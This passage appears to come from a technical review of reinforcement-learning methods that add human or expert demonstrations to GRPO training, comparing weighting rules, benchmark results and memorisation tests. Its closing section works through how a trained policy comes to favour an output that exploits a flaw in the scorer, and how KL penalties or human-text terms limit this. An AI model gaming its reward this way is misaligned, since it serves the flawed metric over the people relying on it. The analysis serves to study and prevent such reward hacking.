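The second hazard is that the human text's weight can be negative, in which case the update makes that text less likely. If the human story in the worked example gets a reward of 0.3 instead of 0.9, it falls below the rollout mean of 0.4, and its weight becomes $0.4 \times (-0.1)/0.141 = -0.28$. Including the story in the mean and standard deviation doesn't help, since its advantage is still negative, at −0.62.

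A negative advantage makes sense for a rollout because the model does write such answers and should do so less. But the model would hardly ever write the human story anyway, so there is little to gain from suppressing it, and the probability goes to tokens that are already likely. Suppose the person wrote the third token in the previous section's three-token vocabulary, where the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A weight of −0.28 changes the tokens' raw scores by +0.20, +0.06 and −0.25, times the step size. The most probable token gains most, so the human text reinforces the habits it was meant to counter.

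This reversal follows from the formula, but there seems to be no published report of it happening in a training run. Rajendhran and colleagues write only that human stories "typically score higher than policy outputs, especially early in training", which leaves room for exceptions. They don't describe a test that would exclude a low-scoring human story from the update.

A rough estimate suggests that exceptions weren't rare by the end of training. If every human story were truly ahead by 0.10, the average lead over the finished model, and each score carried noise of 0.08, noise alone would put the human story below the rollout mean in about one group in eight. Real differences between stories would raise that rate. The lead and the noise figure both come from GPT-5.4, which did the evaluation, so the rate under the training judge could be quite different.

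For a stronger model, the reversal could become the normal case. In the same evaluation, GPT-5.4's stories for prompts of up to 4,000 words averaged 76.9, while the human stories averaged 68.1. GPT-5.4 was judging its own work, but Gemini 3 Flash also scored it slightly higher than the human authors on the earlier rubric, at 80.5 against 78.7. Applying the injection to a model of that level would, on average, train it away from human stories.

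The simplest fix is to set negative weights to zero. Li and colleagues' 2017 rule has the same effect because it uses a human reply only if it scores above the baseline.

### Other ways to put a given answer into the group

The method most similar to the injection appeared a few months earlier in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026). They also train a model to write long texts and add the dataset's own text to each GRPO group. They include its reward in the group's mean and standard deviation, and they keep a KL penalty. They want the added text to raise the mean so that bland rollouts fall below it. Their equations leave it unclear whether the model is also updated on the dataset's text or whether that text only affects the mean and standard deviation. Some of the added texts are not human-written, since one of the two datasets is synthetic.

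Their reward comes from a fine-tuned copy of the model instead of a judge. A text scores well if this copy assigns its tokens high probability, with a correction in favour of tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely. The correction is meant to counter the bland, predictable prose that resulted from training on probability alone. A good human text is often less predictable than a model's own output, so the sign reversal could happen here too. In their check on model-written texts, sentences that a panel of models had picked out as excellent scored slightly below ordinary ones without the correction (−1.11 against −1.08) and above them with it (−0.80 against −0.93). Whether a dataset text raises the mean therefore depends on how well the correction works.

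Wang and colleagues also ran the same training without the added text. On a seven-billion-parameter model, removing it lowered seven of nine benchmark scores and raised the other two by 0.1 and 0.2 points. The largest loss was 2.9 points, on open-ended questions, and the average was 0.7. The benefit is small, and the setup differs from the story experiment in its reward, statistics and KL penalty.

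In mathematics, a reference solution is usually added when every rollout in a group fails, because GRPO then has no reward signal. *Group Contrastive Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a known correct solution to such groups. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) does the same but controls the proportion of successes to failures more carefully. When all eight rollouts fail, the model tries again with a reference solution as guidance, and up to four accepted attempts replace failures. If no attempt is accepted, the reference itself replaces one failure. The advantages are then recomputed over the final group. If the reward depends only on correctness, four successes and four failures get advantages of +1 and −1, whereas a lone reference gets +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each.

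The paper also gives a formula for what such an insertion does on average, which a short derivation makes plain. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers correctly, and let $Q$ be the distribution that the inserted correct answer $y^*$ comes from. The advantages of the failures add up to minus that of the inserted answer, so up to a constant factor the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y^* \sim Q}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\right] - \nabla_\theta \log(1-p)$$

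The second term is the average gradient over wrong answers. The log-probability of a correct answer splits into $\log p$ and $\log \nu_\theta(y^*)$, where $\nu_\theta$ is the model's distribution over its correct answers only. The update is therefore the gradient of

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} - \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, \nu_\theta)$$

The first part raises the odds of a correct answer by any route, and the second draws the model's correct answers towards the inserted kind. Leaving the reference out of the statistics would break this scheme, because $\sigma$ is zero whenever all rollouts fail. With a correctness checker, the weight on a correct reference can't be negative, because a correct solution never scores below the group's average. A story scored by a judge can easily fall below that average, which would make its weight negative.

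*MOER* (2026) likewise counts expert answers in the group's statistics, following LUFFY, an earlier method for reasoning tasks. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, chose a rule that avoids both hazards. Their extra samples are not human either. The model writes them with help from a stronger model, whose probabilities get more say wherever the first model is uncertain. The ordinary rollouts get the usual GRPO advantages among themselves, and a guided sample with reward $R$ gets

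$$A = \alpha\, \frac{\max(R - \mu,\ 0)}{R_{\text{range}}}$$

with $\mu$ again taken from the rollouts alone. $R_{\text{range}}$ is a fixed number, such as the distance between the highest and lowest possible reward, and $\alpha$ decays during training. The next table applies the three rules to the examples above, with a range and an $\alpha$ of 1 for the last rule.

| Rollout rewards | Human reward | Left out of the statistics, times 0.4 | Counted in | Fixed range, no negative weights |
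|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.41 | 1.84 | 0.50 |
| 0.39 to 0.41 | 0.9 | 28.3 | 2.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.28 | −0.62 | 0 |

The fixed range gives the human story the same weight in the first two rows, which seems right, since its lead is the same in both. The drawback is that the rollouts' advantages are still in units of their own standard deviation, so the balance between the two kinds of sample depends on $\alpha$. *ExGRPO* (2025), which reuses the model's own earlier answers, drops the division by the standard deviation.

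For judged tasks, the rule used by Jiang and colleagues looks like the safer starting point, though nobody appears to have tried it with human-written stories.

### Results on short stories

Rajendhran and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B on the same data. They trained the first by supervised fine-tuning on the human stories, the second with plain GRPO using six rollouts per group and no human story, and the third with five rollouts and the injected human story in each group. GPT-5.4 then scored the models' output on 180 new prompts, 30 for each range of requested length, using the training rubric.

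| Requested words | Base model | Imitation alone | Plain GRPO | GRPO with human stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | 40.9 | −40.3 | 58.2 | 57.7 |
| 2,000–3,000 | 33.1 | −61.2 | 53.8 | 55.8 |
| 3,000–4,000 | 31.3 | −57.4 | 54.4 | 58.6 |
| 4,000–6,000 | 18.7 | −64.3 | 48.1 | 50.7 |
| 6,000–8,000 | −1.2 | −69.4 | 45.8 | 45.7 |
| 8,000–12,000 | −11.8 | −71.2 | 37.7 | 44.1 |
| All | 18.5 | −60.6 | 49.7 | 52.1 |

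Most of the improvement came from training on the judge's score, which alone raised the average by 31.2 points. Injecting human stories added another 2.4. Imitation alone made the model far worse. On the shortest prompts, the imitation-trained model wrote about four times the requested length, even though it was the checkpoint with the best validation loss.

The gain from the injection is also uneven. Plain GRPO is level or marginally ahead in two of the six ranges, and the longest range accounts for over 40 percent of the total difference. The model can't have copied the skill of writing at that length, because no human story in training was longer than 4,000 words. It wrote 72 percent of the requested length when trained with human stories and 70 percent when trained without them.

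The differences were smaller on other benchmarks. On EQ-Bench Longform, a related rubric with 12 dimensions, the version with human stories scored 59.8 against 58.2 overall and 54.3 against 51.6 in the longest range. It led by 0.6 points on EQ-Bench Creative and 0.1 on WritingBench, and trailed by 0.9 on LongBench-Write.

It is hard to say how much of this is chance. The judge's noise alone would give the difference between two averages of 30 stories a standard error of about 2 points, which could explain the smaller gaps in the table but hardly the 6.4 points at the longest range. The variation between training runs is a bigger unknown, because each version was trained only once, with one random seed. Rajendhran and colleagues cite the cost of further experiments, but by their figures a run cost just under $500, so a second seed for both GRPO versions would have cost about $1,000.

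Even if the gain is real, its cause is unclear. No part of the method was tested separately, so there is no run with a different peak weight, without the gradual rise, or with the human story counted in the statistics. The reasoning traces are a particular problem because the version with human stories also trained on traces by Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger writer on this rubric than the base model, and the plain GRPO version did not. Better planning learned from those traces could explain a gain on very long stories at least as well as the human prose could. A run with the traces but with model-written stories would help separate the two effects.

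Rajendhran and colleagues note that the comparison slightly handicaps the injection, because it has one fewer rollout per group. Scores on a separate validation set were still rising for both versions when training stopped, and the human-story version was ahead throughout. They think the gap might widen with longer training, but they haven't tested this.

Two annotators with experience in copyediting or freelance writing rated 60 texts, written by three models for the same 20 prompts. Counting ties as half, the version with human stories won 67.5 percent of its comparisons with the base model and 51.2 percent of those with Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size. The plain GRPO version wasn't among the three, so the results support the training recipe as a whole but don't show whether injecting human stories helped. The same is true of the head-to-head rankings by a judge model, which also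 leave out the plain version.

### Memorisation of the human stories

Teacher forcing on a published story makes its exact wording more likely, so the trained model might reproduce it. In the first of two tests for this, Rajendhran and colleagues gave the model only the writing prompt, as an outside user might, and compared its output with the original story. In 500 attempts of 2,048 tokens each, no output shared a run of 20 or more tokens with the original, and only 11 shared a run of 10.

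In the second test, the model also received the reasoning trace from training and the first 50, 100 or 200 tokens of the story. It reproduced at least 50 tokens in a row in about 17 percent of 400 attempts, and all 2,048 tokens (around 1,500 words) in between 6 and 7 percent. Most outputs that matched for 50 tokens matched for more than 1,000, and a longer opening made little difference. The model has evidently memorized the stories it reproduced and can output them when given the right cue.

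The audit can't show that the injection put them there, because it includes neither the base model nor the plain GRPO version. The 160 steps of eight prompts cover 1,280 stories, so the training used each story about once, with a very small learning rate. One such pass seems unlikely to make a model memorize 1,500 words. About a fifth of the stories come from anthologies of work from 1900 to 1950, and some of them may well have been in Qwen3.5-9B's pretraining data. Running the second test on the base model would be an easy way to find out.

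Rajendhran and colleagues keep the stories and traces private, publish the weights of the version trained without human stories, and restrict the other version to academic research.

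## Correcting for text the model did not write: probability ratios, gates and schedules

Human-reference injection leaves the update biased. Correcting it with an importance ratio would require the probability that the human author would write the text, which is unknown. Other methods either replace that probability with another quantity or limit the text's influence in another way.

### The missing denominator

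Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the author answers prompt $x$ with $y$. Weighting the author's answers by the ratio of the model's probability to the author's recovers the policy gradient exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

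The $p$ in the average cancels the $p$ in the denominator, provided the author could write anything the model could.

If the model would write a given human answer with probability 0.01, the ratio of the model's probability to the author's depends on how often the author would write it. The ratio is 0.01 if the author would write it every time, 1 if one time in a hundred, and 10 if one time in a thousand. We cannot tell from a single text which case applies.

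Even with a known author, the ratio for a long text would be useless in practice because it is a product of one ratio per token. If the model gave each token 90 percent of the author's probability, a text of 1,000 tokens would have a ratio of about $10^{-46}$. Developers therefore usually weight each token by its own ratio, which is biased because it ignores how likely the model was to produce the preceding tokens.

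Lv and colleagues write the update from a single token in a form that covers supervised fine-tuning and policy gradients alike:

$$\mathbf{1}_{\text{stable}}\; \frac{\hat{A}}{\pi_{\text{den}}}\; \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$$

The first factor is 0 when clipping removes the token's gradient and 1 otherwise. In PPO, the denominator $\pi_{\text{den}}$ is the token's probability under the model that sampled it. In teacher forcing, it is the token's probability under the current model, since $\nabla \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta = \nabla \log \pi_\theta$. Teacher forcing thus amounts to assuming that the author was as likely as the model to write each token, while a denominator of 1 amounts to assuming that the author was certain to write it. These assumptions are false for human authors but make the denominator easy to compute.

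### GOLD: weighting tokens by the model's confidence

Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, chose a constant denominator. Their method, GOLD (generation by off-policy learning from demonstrations), trains only on human-written references and samples no rollouts. It treats the author as picking at random from the $N$ texts in the training set, so the denominator is the same for all of them and drops out. What remains is

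$$\sum_t \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\; \hat{Q}_t\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

where $\hat{Q}_t$ is an estimate of the reward from token $t$ onwards. With equal rewards, a token to which the model assigns probability 0.9 counts ninety times as much as one at 0.01.

Since $\pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta = \nabla \pi_\theta$, this update raises the sum of the token probabilities, whereas teacher forcing raises the sum of their logarithms. Doubling a token's probability adds 0.69 to the sum of logarithms, whether the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.45 to 0.9. The same changes add 0.01 and 0.45 to the sum of probabilities. The update therefore mostly reinforces tokens that are already likely under the model and does almost nothing for unlikely ones.

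Pang and He wanted this effect because they preferred a model that covers less of what people write but writes it better. Teacher forcing makes a model spread its probability over everything people write, including texts it can't reproduce well. They start from a teacher-forced model and, in some settings, give the confidence weight a minimum of up to 0.2. They also use the teacher-forced model to compute rewards, by estimating how likely a person was to write each token. They keep the return on human text from going negative, so training never lowers the probability of a reference, as it can in the story group.

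At writing questions about a passage, a small network trained with GOLD scored 16.10 BLEU, against 14.23 with teacher forcing. It scored 14.96 when every reference had the same reward, so the confidence weight alone accounted for about two fifths of the gain. GOLD also raised perplexity on unseen human questions from 29 to 158. With the larger pretrained model BART, crowd workers preferred GOLD's questions in 38 percent of 200 comparisons and the teacher-forced model's in 28.5 percent. They also preferred GOLD's output on two summarisation datasets, by about 13 percentage points.

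Pang and He compared GOLD with a method that alternated evenly between teacher forcing and policy gradient, using BLEU as the reward. The alternating method scored 14.55 BLEU, barely above teacher forcing alone. They suspect that the teacher-forcing updates keep pulling the model back to where it started.

These results come from 2020 models that wrote single questions and short summaries, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest. But the loss of coverage still matters for stories. Pang and He name creative writing as a case where GOLD might not produce a variety of good texts for one prompt.

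### LUFFY: reshaping the ratio

In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same preference for likely tokens in mathematics and set out to remove it. Their method, LUFFY, adds one solution by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to each GRPO group, alongside seven rollouts. R1's solution counts in the group's mean, and they don't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantage is 1 minus the mean reward. This advantage shrinks as the model gets better at a given prompt. If all seven rollouts fail, R1's solution gets +0.875 and each rollout gets −0.125. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero.

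Yan and colleagues use complete R1 traces, although *POLARIS* describes them as partial prefixes. They sum over every token of a trace and keep only traces of at most 8,192 tokens that end in the correct answer. Prefix-RFT, a different method that *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) lists separately, does use prefixes, with the model continuing from the opening of an expert's solution.

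Yan and colleagues could in principle have computed R1's probabilities, but they set the denominator of the probability ratio to 1, partly because the two models split text into different tokens and partly to use existing datasets. Their method therefore treats R1's traces like human text, using only the words and not the probabilities of generating them.

The weight on each token is then its probability under the model, as in GOLD. Training sped up at first but soon stalled, because it reinforced the parts of R1's solutions to which the model already gave high probability and neglected the rest. The model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, collapsed faster than in training without demonstrations, and a model with entropy near zero writes almost the same answer every time.

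To counter this, they pass the ratio through a shaping function:

$$f(\pi_\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_\theta + \gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1$$

By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta f(\pi_\theta) = f'(\pi_\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \frac{\gamma\, \pi_\theta}{(\pi_\theta + \gamma)^2}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

The fraction on the right, times the advantage, is the weight on teacher forcing for that token. When the token's probability is 0.01, the fraction is $0.1 \times 0.01 / 0.11^2 = 0.083$, and when it is 0.9, the fraction is $0.1 \times 0.9 / 1^2 = 0.09$. Without shaping, these values would be 0.01 and 0.9, so shaping reduces the ratio between the likely and unlikely tokens' weights from 90 to about 1.1 for the same advantage.

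The change in the token's own raw score also includes a factor of $1 - \pi_\theta$, because a token that is already likely has little room to rise. With that factor, shaping gives the unlikely token a push of 0.082 and the likely one 0.009. Without shaping, the unlikely token gets about 0.01 and the likely one about 0.09, so shaping reverses which token gets the larger push.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated to cover later methods) gives the coefficient as $f'(\pi_\theta)$ times the advantage, omitting the factor $\pi_\theta$. That formula would give the two tokens 8.3 and 0.1, which greatly overstates the emphasis on unlikely tokens.

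Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rollouts only | 45.5 |
| With R1's solutions, no shaping | 44.4 |
| With R1's solutions and shaping | 47.8 |
| The same, without clipping on the rollouts | 50.1 |
| Teacher forcing on R1's solutions, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 |
| Sum of the GRPO and teacher-forcing losses | 40.1 |

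R1's solutions helped only when shaping was used. Removing clipping improved results nearly as much as shaping did, though neither change improved training on rollouts alone. The plain combined objective with a fixed weight (last row) did worse than using no demonstrations, and that model's answers soon grew longer than R1's.

The benefit also depends on $\gamma$. Yan and colleagues tried five values from 0.05 to 0.5, and 0.1 was clearly the best. In an independent reproduction, *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) tried 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 and also chose 0.1. This agreement is some evidence that 0.1 suits mathematics, but text with a different spread of token probabilities could need another value.

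### CHORD: a token weight and a schedule

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, first mixed in R1's solutions without any ratio. Their model's entropy rose sharply, a sign that the demonstrations were disrupting its established behavior. When they used a ratio with a denominator of 1, entropy collapsed, as it had for Yan and colleagues. Their method, CHORD, multiplies the teacher-forcing loss on each token by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability under the model, so tokens with $p$ near 0 or 1 get little weight.

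The table gives the weight on a token's log-probability gradient under each rule, before any reward, advantage or overall coefficient.

| Token's probability | Teacher forcing | Denominator of 1 (GOLD, LUFFY without shaping) | LUFFY with shaping | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
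| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.083 | 0.010 |

LUFFY and CHORD both reduce the weight on tokens the model already finds likely, but CHORD also gives very little weight to the unlikely tokens that LUFFY's shaping was meant to restore. Even LUFFY gives little weight to a token with probability 0.001. Yan and colleagues wanted LUFFY to teach the model unfamiliar reasoning from R1, while Zhang and colleagues applied CHORD to an instruction-tuned model and wanted to preserve what it already did well.

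The other part of CHORD is the coefficient $\mu$ in a weighted average of the two losses, $(1-\mu)\, L_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\, L_{\text{SFT}}$. One version, CHORD-μ, uses ordinary teacher forcing and lowers $\mu$ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps. The usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning is a schedule in which $\mu$ jumps from 1 to 0. The other version, CHORD-φ, adds the token weight and can keep $\mu$ fixed at 0.1.

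Zhang and colleagues tried holding $\mu$ constant without the token weight, but every value they tested, including 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, did worse than the declining schedule. A value of 0.02 did the least damage, but the model hardly improved on GRPO without demonstrations. They think a fixed weight keeps pulling the model towards two different ways of writing, so it never settles. They also tried setting $\mu$ to a target minus the average reward, or to zero once the reward passed the target. This could work, but only after heavy tuning.

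On AMC, a set of competition problems, GRPO alone scored 52.1, the best sequence of imitation and reinforcement learning scored 58.4, CHORD-μ scored 60.8 and CHORD-φ scored 62.5. The order was similar on two harder competitions, although CHORD-μ scored slightly higher than CHORD-φ on one of them. On tasks that require software tools, CHORD-φ beat GRPO by only 1.4 points (78.5 against 77.1).

CHORD-μ also passes on more of R1's style than CHORD-φ does. R1's solutions average 6,132 tokens, while the original model's averaged 659. After training, the model's solutions averaged 6,081 tokens with CHORD-μ and 2,444 with CHORD-φ. Zhang and colleagues consider the smaller shift an advantage because the model learns useful reasoning without copying R1's verbosity. A developer who adds human stories for their style may want the larger shift.

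### SRFT and HPT: entropy and failure as signals

SRFT sets its weights from the model's entropy $H$. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* writes its objective as

$$J_{\text{SRFT}} = w_1 J_{\text{SFT}} + J_{\text{off}} + w_2 J_{\text{pos}} + J_{\text{neg}}$$

Two terms use the demonstrations: plain teacher forcing ($J_{\text{SFT}}$) and LUFFY's off-policy term ($J_{\text{off}}$). The last two terms raise the likelihood of correct rollouts and lower that of incorrect ones. The weight $w_1$ is proportional to $e^{-H}$ and $w_2$ to $e^{H}$, so a more uncertain model (higher $H$) imitates demonstrations less and learns more from its own correct rollouts.

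On five mathematics benchmarks, *SRFT* reports an average of 59.1, compared with 52.5 for supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning and 49.4 for reinforcement learning alone. In a preliminary experiment, even the plain sum of the two losses beat reinforcement learning alone. Yan and colleagues found that the sum did worse than reinforcement learning alone, with the same base model and the same kind of R1 solutions. Nobody seems to have explained the discrepancy, but it suggests that small differences in setup can decide whether a fixed weight helps.

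*Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) reports that training kept collapsing with the version of SRFT in HPT's published code. The problem may be in that code rather than in the method.

HPT, the algorithm by Lv and colleagues, replaces the weight with a switch. For each prompt, it compares the average reward $\bar{r}$ of the rollouts with a threshold $\tau$:

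$$L = \begin{cases} L_{\text{SFT}} & \text{if } \bar{r} \leq \tau \\ L_{\text{GRPO}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the Qwen models, $\tau$ is 0, so the model imitates a demonstration only when all its own attempts have failed and GRPO has no reward signal. ReLIFT and BREAD also use demonstrations after failure.

Limozin, Durech and colleagues note in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) that plain teacher forcing on the demonstrations matched or beat off-policy reinforcement learning in HPT's own ablations. Correcting the ratio seems to add little if a switch already confines imitation to prompts that the model can't solve.

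### Against well-run imitation and then reinforcement learning

LUFFY, SRFT, HPT, Prefix-RFT and ReLIFT all used the same training set of about 46,000 problems with R1 solutions, and each reported better results than the standard supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin and colleagues found that much of this advantage came from badly run supervised fine-tuning in the baseline.

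The main cause was a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training programs split each batch into smaller pieces and add up the gradients before updating the model. When the optimizer's data was kept in CPU memory, DeepSpeed passed only the first piece's gradient to the optimizer and dropped the rest without warning. A second bug, in the OpenRLHF framework, averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results, so tokens in pieces with less text counted too much.

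Fixing both bugs raised supervised fine-tuning from 48.3 to 54.0 on a set of six benchmarks. The larger bug did not affect the mixed methods, which ran in different software, so it lowered only the scores of the baseline they were compared with. SRFT also trained its baseline with a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers used. Limozin and colleagues repeated that baseline and got 48.3, compared with 53.8 using the usual settings.

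With the bugs out of the way, the ranking changed:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six maths benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B, five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 14.4 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 21.5 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, corrected | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 43.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning alone nearly matches the best mixed method on Qwen and beats all of them on Llama. Cutting the reinforcement-learning stage from 500 steps to 50 still gave a score of 55.6 on Qwen, using a little over half of LUFFY's computation. The mixed methods kept a lead only on three benchmarks outside mathematics, where SRFT scored 62.5 and the corrected sequence scored 59.9.

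Llama is the clearest example of why the order of training matters. It starts with little mathematical skill, so nearly all its rollouts fail and provide no useful signal, and demonstrations make up only a small part of each mixed update. When supervised fine-tuning comes first, about 60 percent of its rollouts earn the reward from the start of reinforcement learning.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because most of the figures for mixed methods come from the original papers. When Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY on Qwen, a single run scored 46.3, well below the published 50.1. They also could not confirm that the baselines in the HPT and ReLIFT papers contained the bugs. But the corrected sequence beats even the published scores for mixed methods, and its three runs varied by only a few tenths of a point. The claim that mixing beats the standard sequence on these benchmarks no longer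 has good support.

The test did not include CHORD. Zhang and colleagues had searched over learning rates and training lengths for their imitation baseline and picked the checkpoint with the best test score, which if anything favours the baseline. They also used only 5,000 demonstrations. Mixing may be more useful when demonstrations are scarce, since a separate imitation stage can then overfit, but the evidence is thin. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* found that, with 128 demonstrations, HPT did better when it used them only for imitation than when it combined imitation with reinforcement learning.

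Limozin and colleagues also leave open whether mixing would help after a proper imitation stage, because none of the papers they examined tried it. The 2016 translation system and the 2017 dialogue model both started with imitation and then mixed. For short stories, the imitation stage may be the obstacle, given how badly imitation alone did for Rajendhran and colleagues. They didn't test adding reinforcement learning after that stage, which would have been a natural comparison.

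### Model-written and human-written demonstrations

Apart from GOLD, nearly all of this evidence comes from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. A denominator of 1 also tends to favour familiar tokens in human text, because the tendency comes from the weight, whoever wrote the text. However, the benefit may differ in size with human text, or even become a harm.

Yan and colleagues discard every R1 solution with a wrong answer, so a demonstration's advantage is never negative. But the advantage could be negative when the demonstrations are judged stories, as in the injection, and shaping would not prevent that.

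The style of the demonstrations also matters. When Zhang and colleagues replaced R1 with a weaker model that wrote more like the one in training, the methods that imitate most heavily could gain more. Human prose is probably further from a model's own style than another model's prose is, so human demonstrations might cause more disruption at the start. Zhang and colleagues also tested CHORD on medical questions with no definite answer to check, a task closer to judged writing though still some way from fiction, and both versions earned more reward than GRPO alone.

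The token weights raise a harder problem for stories. An unlikely token in a mathematical solution may open a line of reasoning that the model would not have tried, while in a story it may be the author's unexpected choice of word, or just a name or a misprint. GOLD and CHORD give a token with probability 0.001 a thousandth of the weight it has under teacher forcing, and LUFFY gives it a hundredth. Such weights protect the model from disruption by reducing what it learns from the tokens where the author differs most from it. If the human stories are meant to teach those differences, plain teacher forcing with a small overall weight may work better, but there seems to be no published comparison on human-written stories.

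A stronger model can also supply the probability ratio's denominator, which is missing for human-written text. In the selective guidance of Jiang and colleagues, the expert contributes next-token probabilities while the answer is being written, so the program has each token's probability when it draws the token. For finished human texts, Pang and He mention the nearest substitute, which is to train a separate model on them and use its probabilities as an estimate. For an anthology, that would measure how typical a sentence is of the 431 authors together rather than how likely its own author was to write it.

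## What human samples hold the model to, compared with a KL penalty

During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty restrains a model based on its own answers, while a likelihood term on human samples restrains it based on texts that people wrote. The likelihood term adds a penalty only when those texts become improbable, regardless of how the model distributes the rest of its probability.

### One exploit under each anchor

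Suppose a prompt has two possible outputs. The legitimate one earns a reward of 0.5 and is the only one people write. The other exploits a flaw in the scorer and earns 1. The frozen model writes the exploit 1 percent of the time.

With only the human term, the best policy writes the honest output with probability $\lambda$ divided by the reward gap, as in the earlier case with two answers. The gap here is 0.5, so this probability is $p = 2\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best policy writes the honest output 20 percent of the time and the exploit 80 percent. The exploit disappears only when $\lambda$, the human term's weight, is at least as large as the reward gap, here 0.5. The result doesn't depend on the frozen model's 1 percent, so an exploit that was rare at the start ends up with the same share as a common one, although training may take longer to find it.

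For the KL penalty, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, prove that the best policy is the frozen model with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{frozen}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof substitutes this distribution into the reverse KL:

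$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) = \log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{frozen}})\right)$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on the model being trained, so raising the penalised reward lowers the divergence from $\pi^*$, which reaches zero only when the two distributions are equal. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the exploit against the honest output are

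$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times e^{(1-0.5)/0.1} = 0.0101 \times 148.4 = 1.50$$

which gives the exploit a probability of 0.60. If the frozen model had written it once in 10,000 answers instead of once in 100, the same penalty would have held it to 1.5 percent.

The KL penalty therefore strongly discourages exploits that the frozen model rarely writes, but only weakly discourages those it already tends towards, such as writing too little. Rajendhran and colleagues note that small open models often fall far short of the requested length, and their rubric overrates short stories. Human stories of the right length counteract this, whereas the penalty would do little about it.

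Any particular story has a vanishingly small probability, so the example has to be about classes of texts. The log-probability of a human text splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(\text{honest} \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid \text{honest}, x)$$

The first part is the $\log p$ of the example. The second part concerns which honest text the model writes, and it doesn't compete with the exploit as long as the model can adjust the two parts separately.

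### The KL loss that GRPO programs often use

The figure of 0.60 assumes that the program minimises the reverse KL. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that many programs don't. They estimate the KL divergence from rollouts and then differentiate the estimate, which misses part of the gradient because changing the parameters also changes which texts the model samples. For the simplest estimate, the log-ratio of the two probabilities, the resulting gradient averages to zero, so the penalty doesn't restrain the model.

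The published pseudocode for GRPO uses a less noisy estimate. Differentiating that one gives the gradient of $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{frozen}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, with the two models swapped. This is a forward KL, the direction that teacher forcing minimises, so the loss behaves like teacher forcing on texts by the frozen model. Tang and Munos give its optimum together with a reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{frozen}}(y \mid x)}{\nu - r(x,y)}$$

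where $\nu$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Put the distribution of human texts in place of the frozen model and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, and the formula describes the human term. In the example $\nu$ is then 1, and the honest output gets $0.1/(1 - 0.5) = 0.2$, as before.

The table shows the exploit's final probability under each rule, with $\beta$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.1.

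| Exploit's probability under the frozen model | Reverse KL penalty | Swapped KL loss | Human term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
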